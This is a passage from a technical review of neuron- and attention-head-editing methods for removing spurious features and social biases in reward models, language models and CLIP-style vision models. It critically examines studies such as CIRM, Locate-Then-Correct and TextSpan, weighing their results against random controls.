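When Yan and colleagues put all heads and neurons into one pool, the search selected almost only neurons, even for very small sets. GPT2-medium contributes 24,576 neurons and 384 heads to such a pool, so heads make up 1.5% of it. A random set of 100 components would contain one or two heads on average. Yan and colleagues also found that the neurons had a much stronger combined effect than the heads.

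The two kinds of patch also differed in what they replaced. Patching a neuron replaced its output, but patching a head replaced only its attention weights, not the information it read from each position. Patching the head's full output could have a larger effect.

They then treated all the neurons in a layer's MLP as a single component. This gives LLaMA-13B 40 MLP blocks and 1,600 heads. Limited to ten components, the search selected eight heads and two MLP blocks. In LLaMA-7B, with a limit of fifteen, it selected fourteen heads and one MLP block. Grouping the neurons made it possible to select sets that mix heads and MLP blocks, but these experiments used short arithmetic problems with variables, so they do not show how many heads the search would have selected for gender bias with the neurons grouped.

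The choice of search unit can reverse a ranking even when the network and the task stay the same. Suppose an MLP block has four neurons that contribute +3, +2, −2 and −2 to the spurious answer, and an attention head contributes +2. If only one component can be selected, a search over heads and single neurons picks the neuron that contributes +3. A search over heads and whole blocks picks the head, because the block's total is only +1. Searching over single neurons makes it possible to select only those that push toward the spurious answer, whereas selecting the whole block also includes the neurons that push against it.

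A limit on the number of components also treats very different edits as equal. In GPT2-medium, one head writes to the residual stream through a 64-dimensional output, while one of Yan and colleagues' neurons changes a single coordinate. Which component matters most therefore depends on the unit, the kind of patch and the limit on edits. For removing a spurious feature, it makes sense to compare the units the engineer intends to edit, and it would be fairer to limit how much each edit reduces core-feature accuracy. Matched controls can show whether the chosen heads or neurons do better than random ones of the same kind, but not how heads compare with neurons.

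## Editing individual neurons

A neuron edit sets the outputs of chosen neurons to fixed values and lets the rest of the network run as before. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) applies this to reward models. Its method, CIRM, needs no retraining and targets five features of writing style at once.

In one example, the question is why leaves change colour in autumn. The reward model FsfairX gave −3.03 to a long answer with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone", and −3.05 to a short, correct answer. After the edit, the scores were −3.13 and −3.06, so the correct answer scored higher.

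### How CIRM chooses and fixes neurons

Shinoda and colleagues start with 500 examples from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. They measure five features of each response: its length in characters, the number of paragraph breaks, the share of its tokens that also occur in the prompt, the number of exclamation marks, and the number of bold-text markers. They then record every neuron's activation at the last token, when the model has processed the whole response, and compute its Spearman correlation with each feature. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the relationship doesn't have to be linear.

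For each feature, they select the $k$ neurons with the highest correlations and the $k$ with the lowest. Whenever the edited model scores a response, they hold all these neurons at their median values over the 500 examples. Using medians worked better than setting the neurons to zero or copying their values from one response of a pair to the other.

Each of the five features has its own $k$ with seven possible values, which gives 16,807 combinations. An automatic search tried 100 of them for each of two reward models, GRM and FsfairX. GRM has 2 billion parameters, and FsfairX, which is based on Llama 3, is several times larger.

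| Feature | $k$ in GRM | $k$ in FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5,000 | 500 |
| Paragraph breaks | 5,000 | 100 |
| Overlap with the prompt | 500 | 100 |
| Exclamation marks | 200 | 50 |
| Bold text | 50 | 200 |
| Neurons edited (twice the sum) | 21,500 (1.7%) | 1,900 (0.085%) |

The totals count a neuron twice if it appears in the lists for two features.

### What the edited score estimates

A reward model prefers response $x_1$ to response $x_2$ if $r(x_1) - r(x_2)$ is positive. Let $m$ be the activations of the selected neurons and $m^*$ their medians. CIRM replaces the difference with

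$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

This is the controlled direct effect from the previous section, with the selected neurons held at $m^*$. In Shinoda and colleagues' causal graph, the response affects the reward along two paths, one through $m$ and one directly. CIRM blocks the path through $m$ and treats the remaining direct effect as the effect of content.

However, style can also travel along the direct path. Suppose each response consists of content $u$ and style $s$. The edited difference is then

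$$r(u_1, s_1, m^*) - r(u_2, s_2, m^*)$$

The style terms drop out only if $s$ has no effect on the reward once $m$ is fixed, which means that the selected neurons must carry the whole bias. If they carry only part of it, the edit may or may not correct the ranking. Suppose a correct answer earns 1.0 more than a wrong one for its content, but the wrong answer is longer and gains 0.8 through the selected neurons and 0.6 through others. The unedited model scores the wrong answer 0.4 higher, and the edited model scores the correct one 0.4 higher. If the selected neurons carried only 0.2 of the 1.4, the edited model would still score the wrong answer higher. If the selected neurons also carry some of the content, the edit removes that too.

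The choice of constant matters less when comparing two responses than in the Waterbirds example. If fixing the neurons shifts both rewards by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same.

### Results on reward-model benchmarks

Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with two corrections that use only length and change only the final score. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each character. The regression baseline estimates the part of the reward that length alone predicts and subtracts it.

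The table shows accuracy in percent. The RewardBench columns split the pairs by whether the better response is longer or shorter. In RM-Bench, a second benchmark, the better response has the more elaborate style in the Easy part and the plainer style in the Hard part.

| Reward model | Correction | RewardBench, longer is better | RewardBench, shorter is better | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall |
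|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 89.94 | 89.34 | 86.68 | 45.68 | 67.95 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 88.14 | 90.99 | 84.00 | 51.25 | 68.94 |
| GRM | Regression | 90.62 | 88.35 | 69.52 | 66.96 | 68.89 |
| GRM | CIRM | 90.17 | 89.42 | 86.18 | 47.59 | 68.55 |
| FsfairX | None | 95.14 | 77.93 | 88.43 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 82.39 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| FsfairX | Regression | 93.45 | 85.95 | 59.64 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
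| FsfairX | CIRM | 95.25 | 78.02 | 88.95 | 49.04 | 71.24 |

FsfairX has a length bias, with a gap of 17 points between the two RewardBench columns, and CIRM barely reduces it. Accuracy on pairs where the better response is the shorter one rises only from 77.93% to 78.02%. These percentages are consistent with a subset of about 1,210 pairs, so CIRM gets one more pair right, while the length penalty gets 87 more right. On RM-Bench, CIRM makes FsfairX slightly better on Easy and slightly worse on Hard, which is the opposite of what removing a style bias should do.

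The other features show similarly small changes. When the better response has fewer exclamation marks, CIRM raises FsfairX's accuracy from 71.13% to 72.16%, a gain of one pair out of 97. The same subset for bold text appears to contain only three pairs. When the better response has fewer paragraphs, CIRM lowers accuracy from 90.68% to 89.61% in GRM and from 75.63% to 74.91% in FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the edits for different features may interfere with one another.

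CIRM does better with GRM on RM-Bench, where it gains 1.9 points on Hard and loses 0.5 on Easy. The length penalty gains 5.6 and loses 2.7, and the regression gains 21 and loses 17. CIRM gains the least but has the best ratio of gains to losses.

Tuning may explain some of the difference between the two reward models. The search for $k$ used the same 500 examples as the correlations, so each example changes accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. CIRM's overall gains on the RewardBench test set were smaller than that, at 0.17 points for GRM and 0.12 for FsfairX. A search over 100 settings on so few examples can easily pick one that scores well by chance, and this search picked an edit eleven times larger for GRM than for FsfairX.

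### Results after training on the labels

Shinoda and colleagues also used CIRM to label training data for language models. Each reward model scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a training pair for a language model. They evaluated the trained models with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers, followed by the plain win rate.

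| Language model | Labels from | No correction | Length penalty | Regression | CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GRM | 37.53 / 47.47 | 44.49 / 40.18 | 39.77 / 47.59 | 41.89 / 50.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | FsfairX | 37.78 / 49.74 | 44.03 / 46.88 | 43.11 / 47.07 | 39.49 / 51.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GRM | 58.77 / 57.24 | 61.52 / 50.04 | 59.92 / 55.55 | 59.19 / 56.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | FsfairX | 55.32 / 58.56 | 60.96 / 54.56 | 60.60 / 51.32 | 57.76 / 60.52 |

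The best evidence for CIRM is in the first row. With GRM's labels, CIRM raised Llama-3's length-controlled win rate from 37.53 to 41.89 and its plain win rate from 47.47 to 50.13. Both exceed the 40.63 and 49.61 that Llama-3 reached with labels from an unedited 70-billion-parameter reward model. CIRM improved both rates in three of the four rows. The length penalty gave the highest length-controlled rate in every row but always lowered the plain rate.

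The length penalty probably goes too far, since it reduced the share of training pairs in which GRM chose the longer response from 55% to only 26%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes earlier findings that length corrections often overcorrect. It proposes the narrower goal that reward models ignore length when correctness is the same, so that verbosity alone never makes a wrong answer win.

It is less clear that CIRM's gains come from reduced bias. In GRM's labels, the edit lowered the share of pairs in which the preferred response was longer from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the share in which it had more exclamation marks from 67.6% to 61.9%. In FsfairX's labels, the edit slightly raised the shares for length, paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text, yet both language models trained on these labels improved on both win rates.

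Random variation between training runs could explain some of this. Shinoda and colleagues repeated the Llama-3 and FsfairX experiment, leaving out the edit for one feature at a time. Omitting the exclamation-mark edit, which changes at most 100 of 2.2 million neurons, lowered the length-controlled win rate from 39.49 to 37.06, below the 37.78 without any edit. There is no obvious reason why editing four features would be worse than editing none, so differences of about two points in this experiment may be noise. The 4.4-point gain with GRM is harder to attribute to noise, but the paper doesn't test whether fixing 21,500 random neurons would have produced the same gain.

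### Where the style neurons are

In both reward models, the neurons most correlated with style are mainly in the early layers, except for those correlated with prompt overlap in FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that this exception may come from a summarisation dataset in FsfairX's training, since summaries naturally repeat words from the prompt.

The definition of a neuron used for these edits is broader than in most work, and includes coordinates of the query vectors that attention heads use to decide which positions to attend to. Most of the length neurons are query coordinates. Restricting FsfairX's length edit to MLP neurons would drop more than half of the 1,000 neurons it fixes and miss much of the length signal. Fixing a query coordinate also works differently from fixing an MLP neuron, because it changes where a head attends.

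Shinoda and colleagues point out that queries at the last token can attend to the whole response. But a layer computes its queries before its own attention step, so any information about length in a query must have reached the last token through an earlier layer. The model may therefore use length at the query coordinates after first measuring it in an earlier layer.

Bold text and exclamation marks appear more often in the MLP blocks. In these gated blocks, neuron $i$ has the activation

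$$h_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

The gate projection computes $g_i \cdot x$ and the up projection computes $u_i \cdot x$. CIRM treats the two as separate neurons, so it can hold one constant while the other still varies with the input.

The layer where a bias appears can depend on which activations are measured. *Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026) compared activations on prompts that differed only in one demographic attribute, such as age or religion. In the gate and up projections of three small language models, the 50 neurons with the largest differences were spread across 12 to 22 different layers, often with the most in the middle layers. For the product $h_i$, the average difference was largest in the final layer in all 30 combinations of model, language and attribute. The score is an absolute difference, so it favours neurons with large activations,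 whereas a rank correlation ignores the size of the activations. CIRM's early-layer result therefore depends partly on how it scores neurons and on measuring the two projections separately.

### Selecting neurons by their effect

CIRM's correlations show what information is encoded, but not whether the model relies on it. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that encoding and reliance also differ for individual neurons. The alternative is to choose neurons by the effect of editing them.

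In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) selected neurons to edit in two stages, because testing all 483,328 neurons in Llama-7B one by one would take too much computation. They first shortlisted 150: 50 MLP neurons and 50 attention-head coordinates with large direct contributions to gendered words, and 50 MLP neurons that activate those attention coordinates. They excluded neurons that act mainly at the start token, which precedes every prompt. They then zeroed each candidate in turn, measured the change in gender bias and arithmetic performance, and kept 50.

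The table compares this edit with alternatives. StereoSet combines fairness and fluency in a score where 100 is ideal. The WinoGender gap measures how differently the model treats paired male and female sentences, and is ideally zero.

| Change to Llama-7B | StereoSet | WinoGender gap | Reading accuracy | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5 | 51.9 |
| 50 neurons chosen by tested effect | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5 | 52.0 |
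| 50 neurons chosen by estimated contribution | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5 | 2.0 |
| 50 neurons with the largest activations | 62.8 | 1.16 | 31.5 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning on reversed stereotypes | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5 | 54.2 |

Choosing neurons by tested effect reduced the WinoGender gap by only about 15% but barely harmed the model. Choosing them by estimated contribution reduced bias further but severely damaged the model, and a damaged model can look unbiased because it no longer distinguishes between sentences. In Vicuna-7B, a related chat model, zeroing the 50 neurons with the largest activations cut the gap from 1.16 to 0.13, while reading accuracy fell from 66.0% to 29.5%.

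Two neurons in an early layer account for much of the damage. Zeroing just these two in Llama-7B lowered reading accuracy from 63.5% to 31.5% and arithmetic accuracy from 51.9% to 7.5%. They also ranked among the ten most important neurons for gender bias, even when Yu and Ananiadou averaged over 1,000 sentences. They activate strongly at the start token, which cannot receive information from later tokens, so their activation there is the same for every prompt and cannot encode whether the prompt mentions a nurse or a guard. Zeroing them removes a constant that later layers depend on.

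Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the same problem in a controlled test. Zeroing 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B lowered its margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations barely varied between questions. The selected neurons therefore had a larger effect than random ones even though they carried nothing specific to the question. CIRM avoids this particular error because a constant neuron cannot correlate with length, and holding it at its median changes nothing.

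A selection score can also include the cost of the edit. Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, looked for neurons that help a model answer test questions it saw during training. They replaced activations with those of the original base model, in groups of 512 neurons, and scored each group by

$$C = \Delta_{\text{contaminated}} + 1 - \Delta_{\text{clean}}$$

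where each $\Delta$ is the loss of accuracy from the replacement, in a model trained on the test questions and in one that was not. Patching the top 5,000 neurons, 1.4% of the total, lowered the accuracy of a heavily contaminated LLaMA2-7B from 80.0% to 30.2%. A model trained on unrelated instructions went from 20.2% to 21.5%. Beyond 20,000 neurons, the accuracy of both contaminated and clean models declined.

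The edit also lowered the score of a model trained on legitimate practice problems from 35.0% to 28.5%. Zhu and colleagues attribute that drop to the model losing familiarity with the benchmark's format. But patching in the base model's activations could equally have removed some of the mathematics learned in training.

### Neurons that serve several features

Even a well-chosen neuron may have more than one function. Barez and colleagues attribute this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a pattern across many of them. Editing one of these neurons affects every feature whose pattern includes it.

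In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from zeroing neurons, by which they mean coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. For each class in a dataset, they took the 30% of coordinates that were most active in GPT-2. The lists for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, about twice the overlap expected by chance. They then zeroed the half of the coordinates most active for one topic of news article, which lowered accuracy by 87 points on that topic and about 16 on the others. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing 30% of the coordinates lowered accuracy by 93 points on the target topic and 66 on the others.

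These edits are far larger than CIRM's, so they should cause more unintended damage. Haider and colleagues reduced the damage by zeroing a coordinate only when its value lay within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the target topic. This lowered the loss on other topics to 6 points in GPT-2 and 48 in Llama, with nearly the same effect on the target topic. The method works only to the extent that topics produce different ranges of values, and a continuous feature such as length has no single range to block.

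If a neuron responds equally to the spurious and core features, adjusting it cannot separate them. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) shows this with words that have two meanings. For "match", setting neurons that did not distinguish the two senses to their average outputs damaged both senses equally. The same edit to neurons that did distinguish them was 5.5 times more specific. For Waterbirds, this suggests scoring neurons by how much more they respond to the background than to the bird.

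Social biases also often share neurons. When Martra and colleagues listed the top 1% of neurons for each demographic attribute in two Llama models, any two lists had roughly a third to a half of their neurons in common. Their selection score did not distinguish neurons that push towards a stereotype from neurons that push against it, so the lists contained both. As they zeroed more neurons, the overall bias could rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Similarly, a neuron's correlation with length does not show whether it raises or lowers the reward, so CIRM may disable neurons that were reducing the length bias.

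One response is to edit learned sparse features, which have narrower meanings, instead of neurons. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, 2025) could steer CLIP's output towards about 1% of 5,000 concepts with neurons and about 11% with sparse features.

### Features spread over many neurons

A feature can also have several copies, and a short list of neurons may cover only some of them. Yavuz tested this with riddles that require an intermediate answer, such as identifying Simba in order to reach "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about Simba made the model favour "Simba" over "Scar". Similar patches worked for 28 of 32 combinations of riddle and model. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to insert the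 information and change the answer. If a spurious feature has the same redundancy, removing one subset could leave the other working.

Methods that select as few neurons as possible are especially likely to miss copies. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse classifier to find neurons that predict whether Gemma 3 4B will answer a question incorrectly. Of the 22 neurons it chose across three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron it had not chosen. Refitting the classifier to resampled data also changed which neurons it chose. On average, two selections shared 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either.

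CIRM handles duplicates better, because two neurons that correlate equally well with length both rank highly and enter the list. But long lists also include weaker candidates. Across 500 responses, the correlation between length and an unrelated neuron would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.045. Among 1.25 million such neurons, the top 5,000 would all have correlations above roughly 0.12. An engineer can check for chance correlations by recomputing them on new responses and keeping only the neurons that rank highly both times.

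## Switching off attention heads in image models

CLIP's image encoder is unusually well suited to head edits. ViT-B/16, the smallest of the three versions discussed here, has 144 heads, few enough to test one at a time. CLIP's most influential heads write almost directly to the final image vector, which shares a space with text, so an engineer can describe a single head's contribution in words by comparing it with sentences. Other vision transformers lack this shared space, so *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* fits a linear map from their components to CLIP's space before describing them.

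### Describing heads with TextSpan

Gandelsman and colleagues introduced TextSpan, an algorithm that finds the sentences that best explain how a head's output varies between images. It starts with 3,498 general image descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT. For each description it computes the inner product of its text vector $r$ with the head's output $c_k$ on every image $k$, and selects the description whose inner products vary most. It then removes that direction from the outputs,

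$$c_k \leftarrow c_k - \frac{\langle c_k, r\rangle}{\|r\|^2}\, r$$

and from the remaining descriptions, so that the next choice has to explain something new.

In ViT-L/14, the middle-sized model, one head's list begins with photos taken in Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro, and another's with an arch, a triangle and an oval. Other lists have no obvious theme, such as one that includes a police car, Laos, an alpine chalet and a desert sandstorm. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six CLIP models and reported higher entanglement scores for the smaller ones (0.44 to 0.54) than for the larger ones (0.34 to 0.36), so head labels are probably less reliable in small models.

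To reduce background bias on Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists, picked out the heads that seemed to encode location, and replaced their contributions with averages. Worst-group accuracy in ViT-L/14 rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. As a control, they ablated five random sets of ten heads and reported the best result, 57.7%. The best random set therefore gained 10 points, compared with 25 for the chosen heads. In the largest model, ViT-H/14, ablating the chosen heads raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%, while the best random set had no effect.

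### How Locate-Then-Correct chooses heads

Reading the lists takes time, and two readers may disagree about them. Yeo and colleagues' method, Locate-Then-Correct, instead compares the model's right and wrong answers. It uses only mismatched images, such as a waterbird in a forest, where the background and the bird suggest different answers. The heads that respond to the background probably had the most influence when the model gets such an image wrong, and the heads that respond to the bird probably did when it gets the image right.

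For each image, the method finds the head that contributes most to the model's answer over the alternative, and gives that head one vote. Let $V_{\text{wrong}}$ and $V_{\text{right}}$ be a head's share of the votes on wrongly and correctly classified images. The head counts as spurious if

$$V_{\text{wrong}} - V_{\text{right}} > \gamma$$

and as a class head if the reverse difference exceeds $\gamma$. The threshold $\gamma$ is one divided by the number of heads that received any votes.

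Suppose three heads receive votes, so $\gamma$ is about 0.33. Head A gets 60% of the votes on wrong answers and 15% on right ones, so it is spurious. Head B gets 10% on wrong answers and 55% on right ones, so it is a class head. Head C is neither, despite its large influence, because it gets 30% of the votes on both.

The restriction to mismatched images matters most in ViT-B/16, the smallest model. When Yeo and colleagues used all images, the method mixed up spurious heads and class heads in that model, and worst-group accuracy after the edit was 15% instead of 73.3%. Using all images lowered this accuracy by only two points in ViT-H/14 and did not change which heads the method found in ViT-L/14.

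The edit has two parts. It sets the spurious heads to their mean outputs, and it strengthens the class heads. For the second part, GPT-4o lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds. Each difference becomes a unit vector $u$ between two text vectors, and each class head's output $z$ becomes

$$z + \langle z, u\rangle\, u$$

which doubles its component along $u$. This step could easily strengthen the wrong feature. One pair that the paper gives as an example is "water background" and "land background", which is the spurious feature itself. The result therefore depends on choosing heads that carry little information about the background.

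### Results on Waterbirds

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. "Zero-shot" is CLIP without edits or any training on the task. The two projection methods work on whole vectors instead of heads. One uses a language model to identify harmful and helpful directions, then removes the harmful ones from the image vector and strengthens the helpful ones. The other adjusts the text vectors so that captions differing only in background become more alike.

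| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| TextSpan | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Projection of the image vector | 57.5 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| Projection of the text vectors | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, ablation only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, strengthening only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
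| Both, with predicted background labels | 61.8 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

With both parts, Locate-Then-Correct beats the other methods in every model, although its small lead over text projection in ViT-L/14 could be due to sampling error. It is also more consistent than text projection, which works well in two models but fails badly in the third.

Most of the improvement comes from strengthening the class heads, which alone adds 18 to 28 points, compared with 7 to 13 for ablating the spurious heads alone. Doing both adds 6 points over strengthening alone in ViT-B/16, but less than 2 in the larger models. In ViT-L/14 the method identifies just one spurious head, which may explain why ablating it helps less than ablating all of TextSpan's location heads.

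The random heads in the last row are a weak control for ablation, because the edit both ablates and strengthens them. Strengthening a random head may amplify the background, which alone could explain the low scores. Gandelsman and colleagues only ablated their random heads, and their best random set gained 10 points in ViT-L/14, more than the 7 points from Yeo and colleagues' chosen head. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different numbers of heads and started from different baselines. TextSpan scored 72.9% in this model in the original work but 61.8% in Yeo and colleagues' reproduction, perhaps because the two groups read the lists differently.

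The method needs labels for both bird and background to find mismatched images. Yeo and colleagues had 240 mismatched images. About a fifth of the labelled images was enough in some models, but ViT-B/16 needed more. CLIP can predict the background labels itself. Using its predictions made little difference in the two larger models but lowered ViT-B/16's score by more than 11 points. The method still needs the bird labels to identify which answers were wrong.

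Yeo and colleagues also tested the Waterbirds heads on CounterAnimal, which contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual habitats. The full edit raised accuracy in unusual habitats by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, while TextSpan and both projection methods lowered it. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) found in *Concept Regions Matter* that many CounterAnimal errors come from unusual viewpoints, changes of scale and confusion between similar animals, so background may not be the main difficulty in this test.

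### Background heads and association heads

A head can encode the background without linking it to the bird. Yeo and colleagues looked for heads that encode the background by changing the task to naming the background and counting votes on mismatched images that the model answered correctly. They found different heads from those behind the wrong bird labels. Ablating the new heads greatly reduced accuracy at naming the background, much more than ablating the earlier ones did.

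They concluded that the earlier heads associate the background with a type of bird. As a further test, they had CLIP choose between captions that named both the bird and the background, such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Ablating the association heads lowered accuracy only slightly, so the model could still recognise both.

The arithmetic of CLIP's scores shows how this is possible. Let $\Delta c$ be the change in a head's output when a forest replaces a lake behind the same bird. The head changes the two answers by

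$$\langle u_{\text{waterbird}} - u_{\text{landbird}},\, \Delta c\rangle \quad\text{and}\quad \langle u_{\text{water}} - u_{\text{land}},\, \Delta c\rangle$$

where each $u$ is the text vector for a caption. An association head has a large first product and a small second one. For instance, the products might be 1.2 and 0.1 for an association head, and 0.4 and 1.5 for a background head. Ablating the association head would then remove three times as much of the spurious effect and cost almost none of the model's ability to describe the scene.

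People who choose heads by reading TextSpan's lists mostly select background heads, because the sentences listed for those heads mention places. Ablating them can fix a bird classifier, but it also damages a system that searches for beach photographs. Locate-Then-Correct selects heads by their effect on the bird label, so it is more likely to preserve that search ability.

Unlike with backgrounds, the same heads encoded gender and linked it to occupations, so ablating them removed both the gender information and the link. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the two cases differ because a background fills much of the image, while gender is part of the person and takes up less space.

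### Gender and age bias

Yeo and colleagues' results on gender show that a smaller accuracy gap can be misleading, because editing random heads also reduces it. In ViT-B/16, ablation alone lowered the average gap between men and women from 74.0 to 43.9 points for the model's ten most biased occupations, and the full edit lowered it to 10.0. Applying the full edit to random heads lowered it to 30.5. In all three models, the random edit reduced the gap for the ten most biased occupations more than ablating the correct heads did.

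One likely reason is that these occupations were chosen for their extreme gaps in the unedited model, so almost any change to the model would tend to make the gaps less extreme. Another is that a gap can shrink because accuracy falls for both groups. Averaging over all the tested occupations avoids the first problem. On that measure, ablating the chosen heads lowered the gap in ViT-L/14 from 12.9 to 10.7 points, while the random edit raised it to 14.6.

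In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) tested ViT-L/14 on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations from FACET, a fairness benchmark. For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's output over the photographs and compared the average with text vectors for the occupation and for demographic groups, such as "Woman" or "Older person". A head was a candidate only if its average output matched one demographic group clearly better than the others and had some relation to the occupation.

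They measured bias with Cramér's V, which shows how strongly the predicted occupation depends on the demographic group among people with the same true occupation. For $N$ people in two groups it is

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / N}$$

where $\chi^2$ is the usual test statistic for independence. It ranges from 0, for no dependence, to 1. The control ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times.

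| Heads ablated | Accuracy (%) | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| None, gender bias | 64.30 | 0.381 |
| Four gender heads | 64.72 | 0.362 |
| Four random heads | 64.16 ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |
| None, age bias | 64.30 | 0.224 |
| Three age heads | 64.50 | 0.222 |
| Three random heads | 63.87 ± 0.45 | 0.226 ± 0.001 |

Switching off the gender heads reduced bias by only 5%, but this is far outside the range for random sets of heads. The gender heads had some advantage because Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds and kept the one that gave the lowest bias on these same photographs without lowering accuracy. If the results for random sets followed a normal distribution, the lowest bias among 2,400 of them would be about 0.007 below average. The observed reduction was 0.019, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it.

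The effect was much larger for some occupations. The unedited model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. After the edit, it labelled 55.3% of the women as nurses, and the share it correctly identified as doctors rose from 13.4% to 29.6%. The results for men barely changed. One head in the last layer accounted for 87% of the reduction in bias for doctors.

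However, accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points because the model now labelled more of them as doctors. The edit removed a cue that had helped the model identify nurses but had lowered its accuracy on female doctors, and it did not make the model better at telling the two jobs apart. Among craftspeople, the edit reversed the accuracy gap between men and women. The share the model recognised fell from 41.5% to 38.6% for men and rose from 31.6% to 41.1% for women. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend ablation for diagnosing bias, not for repairing it.

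Age was harder to locate. CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of older ones, and ablating the three age heads left both figures almost unchanged. The test included only 29 older guards, so it could miss a small improvement. The most influential gender head was also one of the age heads, and ablating the age heads lowered gender bias by 0.015, far more than it lowered age bias. CLIP may use many components to represent age, or the text vectors for age groups may not identify the right heads well.

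### CIGMA and background reliance

In *CIGMA*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) looked for background heads without background labels. They studied three models that answer questions about images: InternVL2-26B, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-1.5-13B. For each correctly classified image, they trained a mask to keep few pixels while preserving the model's prediction. They called the 35% of pixels with the highest mask values the foreground and replaced the rest with the image's average colour.

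Let $q$ be the model's class probabilities for the full image and $q^{\text{fg}}$ its probabilities when only the foreground remains. The background's influence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. A head's score is the average reduction in this divergence when the head is zeroed:

$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{JS}\big(q_i,\, q_i^{\text{fg}}\big) - \mathrm{JS}\big(q_i^{(-h)},\, q_i^{\text{fg},(-h)}\big)\Big]$$

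Here $(-h)$ marks a run without head $h$. The method zeroes the 16 heads with the highest scores.

On three standard sets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet), *CIGMA* reports that accuracy rose by 7.6 to 24.8 points and background reliance fell by 79.5% to 88.1%. Background reliance is the background's influence divided by the combined influence of the background and foreground.

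These gains are large, but the method may misidentify the background because its mask comes from the model's own predictions. If a model recognises gulls by the water around them, the mask will treat the water as foreground. The score would then miss the heads that carry the spurious feature and penalise heads that respond to pixels the model hardly needs. The reported reduction in reliance is also partly circular, because Maliha and Hougen compute it from the same quantity and images they used to choose the heads. The accuracy gains don't have this problem, but they don't show why the model improved.

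### Attention to a spurious region

A map of where a head attends is even weaker evidence. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied the text that hospitals stamp in the corners of chest X-rays. They began with a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs, in which one head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre in 123 of 200 X-rays. When they painted over the text with the surrounding texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those 123 X-rays and stayed about the same in the other 77.

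They then ablated this head in a similar model that had been fine-tuned to classify X-rays. The prediction changed for 4.9% of the 123 images where the head attended to the corner and 5.2% of the others. Ablating two more suspicious heads along with it raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%, so the edit still did not affect the 123 images more than the others.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components also carry information about the text and make up for the missing heads. But the classifier may not rely on the text. The painting experiment measured attention but not diagnoses, and the head already attended to corners in a model that had not been trained on X-rays, so it may respond to any patch with strong contrast. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnoses change would help distinguish these explanations.

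### Accuracy gains without a target bias

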